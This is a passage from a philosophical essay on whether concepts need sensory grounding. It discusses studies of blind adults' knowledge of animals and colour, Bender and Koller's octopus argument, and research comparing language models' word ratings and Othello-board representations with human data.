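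However, Prinz's claim is about what concepts are made of. He thought their content depends largely on what reliably causes them, as in Dretske's theory. On this view, the doctor's concept consists of images of a rash but is about a virus. So even if Prinz is right about all human concepts, it doesn't follow that they get their content from observation alone.

In 2006, Edouard Machery criticised the evidence for strong concept empiricism. The rival theory is that we have amodal representations, which don't belong to any particular sense, as well as modal ones, which do. Machery argued that many experiments count against only one simple version of this theory. Another version might explain the delay over blenders if we store facts about sounds together, in an amodal form, and take time to switch to a different group of facts. Supporters of amodal representations also agree that people use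 images for some tasks, such as counting the windows in their home from memory. Showing that people use images in one task is therefore weak evidence that all concepts consist of images.

Number is a particularly hard case for the strong claim. People can compare a number of flashes with a number of beeps almost as accurately as they compare two sets of flashes, which suggests that they represent number in a form that isn't specific to sight or hearing. Chalmers, relying on a 2023 review by Kaup and colleagues, says the current consensus is that modal and amodal representations both play central roles, and that the evidence about mathematics strongly favours amodal ones. This supports only the weak claim about people. Chalmers adds that even Barsalou allows that an AI system might have amodal concepts.

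One person may also represent the same fact in both ways. Wang, Bi and colleagues (2020) scanned people's brains while they thought about the colours of fruit and vegetables. In sighted people, information about the colours appeared both in areas that respond when they see colours and in a part of the temporal lobe that isn't specifically visual. In people blind from birth, it appeared only in that part of the temporal lobe.

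### Do elephants have fur?

John Locke thought that a blind person could learn to say that marigolds are yellow while mistakenly supposing that "yellow" names a texture. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people about common animals. They chose animals partly because most of us learn what large animals are like by looking at them, even though we could in principle touch them.

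Participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals into piles, first by shape, then by skin texture and colour. The table shows how closely the two groups' sortings agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement. It also shows how easily sighted people could describe their piles, measured roughly as the chance that two words they used for the same animal's pile were identical.

| Sorting by | Agreement between blind and sighted groups | Ease of description |
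|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind and sighted participants agreed least about colour. The sighted participants consistently sorted animals into piles by colour, such as white animals and grey animals, but the blind participants' sortings showed no such groups. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have agreed with sighted people most about colour, because it was the easiest to describe.

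Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people infer most of what they know about an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. This works well for shape and texture, because most birds have wings and feathers, but less well for color, because polar bears, swans and sheep have nothing in common that would tell us they are all white. The participants' mistakes support this explanation. Given a choice of skin, scales, feathers or fur, 30 percent of the blind participants said that elephants have fur and half said that hippos do, as we might expect of mammals. Just over half said that sharks have scales, while three quarters of the sighted participants said skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too small to see easily. Asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe was the odd one out in shape, most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird, while most sighted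 people chose the parrot.

Blind participants also made fewer fine distinctions. Both groups ranked elephants and rhinos as larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted group consistently ranked bears as larger than cows. The two groups' average rankings were almost identical, though individual blind participants varied much more.

Someone who believes that elephants are furry has a false belief about their surface, and a false belief has content. The participants had probably never touched an elephant, so they could have beliefs about its surface without observing it directly. An empiricist can reply that the participants had felt dogs and cats, and could combine those experiences as Hume's reader combines gold with pavements. Kim and colleagues couldn't rule out a similar explanation, suggested by Locke, that shape was easier than colour because blind people know shapes through touch,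 while no sense other than sight detects colour.

### Two stop signs and two books

Colour is therefore the better test. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people. Barratt (2021) describes its three experiments in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*. Across the study, participants named common colours for 54 objects. Almost all the sighted participants said that bananas are yellow, but only half the blind participants did.

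The groups were much more alike when the researchers asked how colours work. Both expected two strawberries to have the same colour, and also two stop signs, because a stop sign's colour helps it do its job, but thought two books were less likely to match. They made similar judgements about objects on an imaginary island, including green gems that provided power and yellow devices that sprayed chemicals. The participants could not have seen or heard about these objects before, so they must have applied general ideas about colour. About half of each group said that objects such as stop signs have their colours by convention, and about a quarter said that the colour makes the object easier to see.

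In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people blind from birth and 59 sighted people how many colours various manufactured objects would have. Both groups gave higher numbers for objects whose makers would want them to be colourful, such as a book of fairy tales, than for similar objects such as an instruction manual. The correlation between an individual's estimates and those of a sighted comparison group averaged 0.59 for blind participants and 0.72 for sighted participants. One blind participant explained that fairy tales are usually for children and that colours attract children's attention, while a sighted participant mentioned the books at home.

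These people aren't making Locke's mistake. Kim and colleagues mention a blind girl, Kelli, who knew at four that only eyes can detect colours and that only physical things have them. Some less obvious associations also seem not to require sight. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people blind from an early age judged red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people did.

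People who know about colour don't always use that knowledge, however. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier study in which blind people who knew the colours of common objects were less likely than sighted people to consider colour when judging how similar the objects were. Blind people also lack whatever Mary would learn by leaving her room. They seem to have beliefs about colour without knowing what colours look like. An empiricist could insist, as Chalmers does, that nobody fully has the concept "yellow" without knowing what yellow looks like. This is weaker than the original claim that there could be no content about colour at all without sight, because it makes sight a requirement only for full understanding.

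### The octopus and the bear

The people in these studies could hear and touch, so the studies can't show whether language alone is enough. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that it isn't. They defined meaning as a relation between linguistic forms, such as written words, and what speakers intend to communicate with them. They concluded that a system that learns only from forms can't learn meaning.

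In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus, which knows nothing about life on land, taps the cable and learns to predict the replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one speaker. It manages small talk well enough. Then the other speaker reports that an angry bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would have no idea what to suggest. They tried a similar request on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got no useful advice.

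Current language models answer such requests sensibly, so the example no longer works as a prediction about them. But the octopus had heard only two people, while language models learn from enormous amounts of text, including a great deal about bears. Bender and Koller could still say that good answers don't show understanding. Lyre thinks the octopus example rests on the intuition that reference requires causal contact with the world. If so, the example is less convincing than it looks, because the octopus does have indirect contact. Coconuts on an island cause the speaker to write about them, and those messages cause the pulses in the cable.

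### What do language models know about smell?

Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, proposes testing this empirically. If models with and without sensory input represent the same concepts in measurably different ways, human data can help show which kind models people better. If there is no measurable difference, there is little reason to think sensory input matters here.

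Xu and colleagues (2025) made a large comparison of this kind in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They asked several language models to rate about 4,400 words on the same features that thousands of people had rated in two earlier projects. Some features were about the word's meaning, such as how pleasant or familiar it is. Others were about how strongly people experience the thing through a sense, such as sight or smell, or through actions of a body part, such as the hand or foot. The models' ratings were most similar to people's on features that don't involve the senses or movement, less similar on sensory features, and least similar on features involving movement. Models that had learned from images as well as text came closer to people on visual features.

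Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, see this as a useful way to separate what different kinds of experience contribute to concepts. That seems right, but the effect of images is hard to isolate in commercial models. GPT-4, for example, differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides its training on images. Researchers also disagree about whether to classify GPT-4 as visually trained. Xu and colleagues treat it as such, while Hauptman and colleagues describe the version they tested as trained only on text.

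A later paper, *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, mentions that when Wu and colleagues gave models further training on some of the human ratings, the models' ratings of sensory and motor features improved substantially. The training gave the models more information about what people experience, but no sense organs or limbs. At least part of the gap may instead have been due to missing information that text can supply.

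The information that people write down is also uneven. According to Hauptman and colleagues, some smaller language models name the wrong colour for a banana, such as green, because people mention unusual colours more often than obvious ones. GPT-4 did better on their own task, which was to estimate how many colours objects have. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.50 with those of both blind and sighted people. It agreed with people that fairy tale books are more colourful than manuals, but some of its answers were strange, such as its estimate for scrapbooking tape.

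Chalmers doubts that images add much to performance on text-only tasks. He notes that versions of GPT-4 with and without images got equal or very similar results on law exams and other standardised tests. He also expects a model given images and an equally powerful model given full descriptions of them to answer questions equally well. He accepts that the model with images might still have sensory concepts that the other lacks.

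### Is text a sense?

An empiricist can reply that language models observe text. The words in a user's message come from outside the model, like the readings in the lamp room. Text also counts as sensory input for Chalmers, because he requires only one of his three features. Likewise, the octopus senses the pulses in the cable.

This reply suits Daniel C's argument, since his proof doesn't require the inputs to come from eyes or ears. In an example from Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained separate programs, called probes, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time. A probe might pick up information the model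 doesn't use, so the researchers also changed the internal activity, and the model's moves changed to match the altered board. The model represents a board it was never shown, and since the moves determine the position, Daniel C's induction can assign a class of move lists to each state of the board.

But this reply saves the claim by making it much weaker. Hume's copy principle was supposed to explain why a particular idea has its content. If a model can get content about scarlet from the letters of the word "scarlet", which don't resemble the color, that explanation no longer applies. The weaker claim is only that an agent needs some kind of input to learn about its surroundings. Hardly anyone denies this, and even a rationalist who thinks our most important concepts are innate can accept it.

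Chalmers describes a puzzle that makes it even harder to say which inputs are sensory. A model receives both images and text as sequences of numbers. Someone could translate an image file into text, and a powerful model might process both versions equally well. Chalmers asks why the image should then give the model sensory concepts if the text doesn't. Perhaps neither does, or perhaps only the image does, because the model uses images and text differently. He leans towards saying that a text-only model can sense when it processes a suitable translation of an image.

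Suppose, similarly, that sensor 1 in the lamp room breaks and a woman called Mira takes its place. She watches the lamp and types 1 when she sees light and 0 when she doesn't. The program still receives s1 = 1 and processes it exactly as before. Whether we call this observation or testimony depends on what is at the other end of the wire, and the program has no information about that.

### Borrowing from people who can see

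The other main empiricist reply is that blind people and language models borrow their content from speakers who have the senses they lack. Putnam pointed out that most of us can use "elm" to talk about elms even if we can't tell an elm from a beech, because we rely on people who can. In the same way, a blind person can use "yellow" to talk about yellow by relying on people who see it.

Chalmers accepts much of this. He imagines adding language to a pure thinker, so that it can receive and produce sentences but has no sight, hearing or touch. After receiving enough sentences about Obama, it could think about Obama, just as we can think about people we have only read about. It could also use "red" correctly, though with only a partial understanding. If it had an exact duplicate on Twin Earth, the word "water" would refer to a different liquid for each of them.

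In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) compare words to entries in a codebook that a community shares. A model can learn from text which entries are similar and how they combine. But Xie and Alanwar hold that the content of each entry is in the person who receives the word, and that the senses put it there. A model without sensors can only infer this content from the neighbouring entries.

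Their account seems right about what yellow looks like, which nobody has managed to put into words, but less convincing about the rest of what we know about colours and animals. Blind participants who inferred that two stop signs would match were right about stop signs, and it is hard to see why their belief should have less content than the same belief in someone who had looked at the signs.

In some cases the borrowing is obvious. When Hauptman and colleagues asked GPT-4 why it had chosen a certain number of colours for an instruction manual, its explanation began "Most I've seen". It had never seen a manual, so the phrase must have come from the way sighted people write.

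Borrowing may well explain how these words refer to colours. It also leaves the empiricist with a claim worth defending, that nobody could talk about yellow unless somebody had seen it. But that claim is about a community, and for a blind person or a language model, other people made the observations. This contradicts premise 2 of Daniel C's argument, because those people are outside the agent's model. Suppose Mira stops reporting on the lamp and instead types 1 whenever someone sits on the sofa. The reading s1 = 1 is now about the sofa, or soon will be, although nobody has changed the program.

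Even the claim about communities is doubtful if it requires a matching sense. No one has ever perceived radio waves, but physicists have detailed beliefs about them. An empiricist can correctly answer that physicists observe the instruments that detect radio waves, but they don't need any particular sense to do this. One physicist can watch a needle move while another, who is blind, listens to a detector click, and both can learn the same things about the waves.
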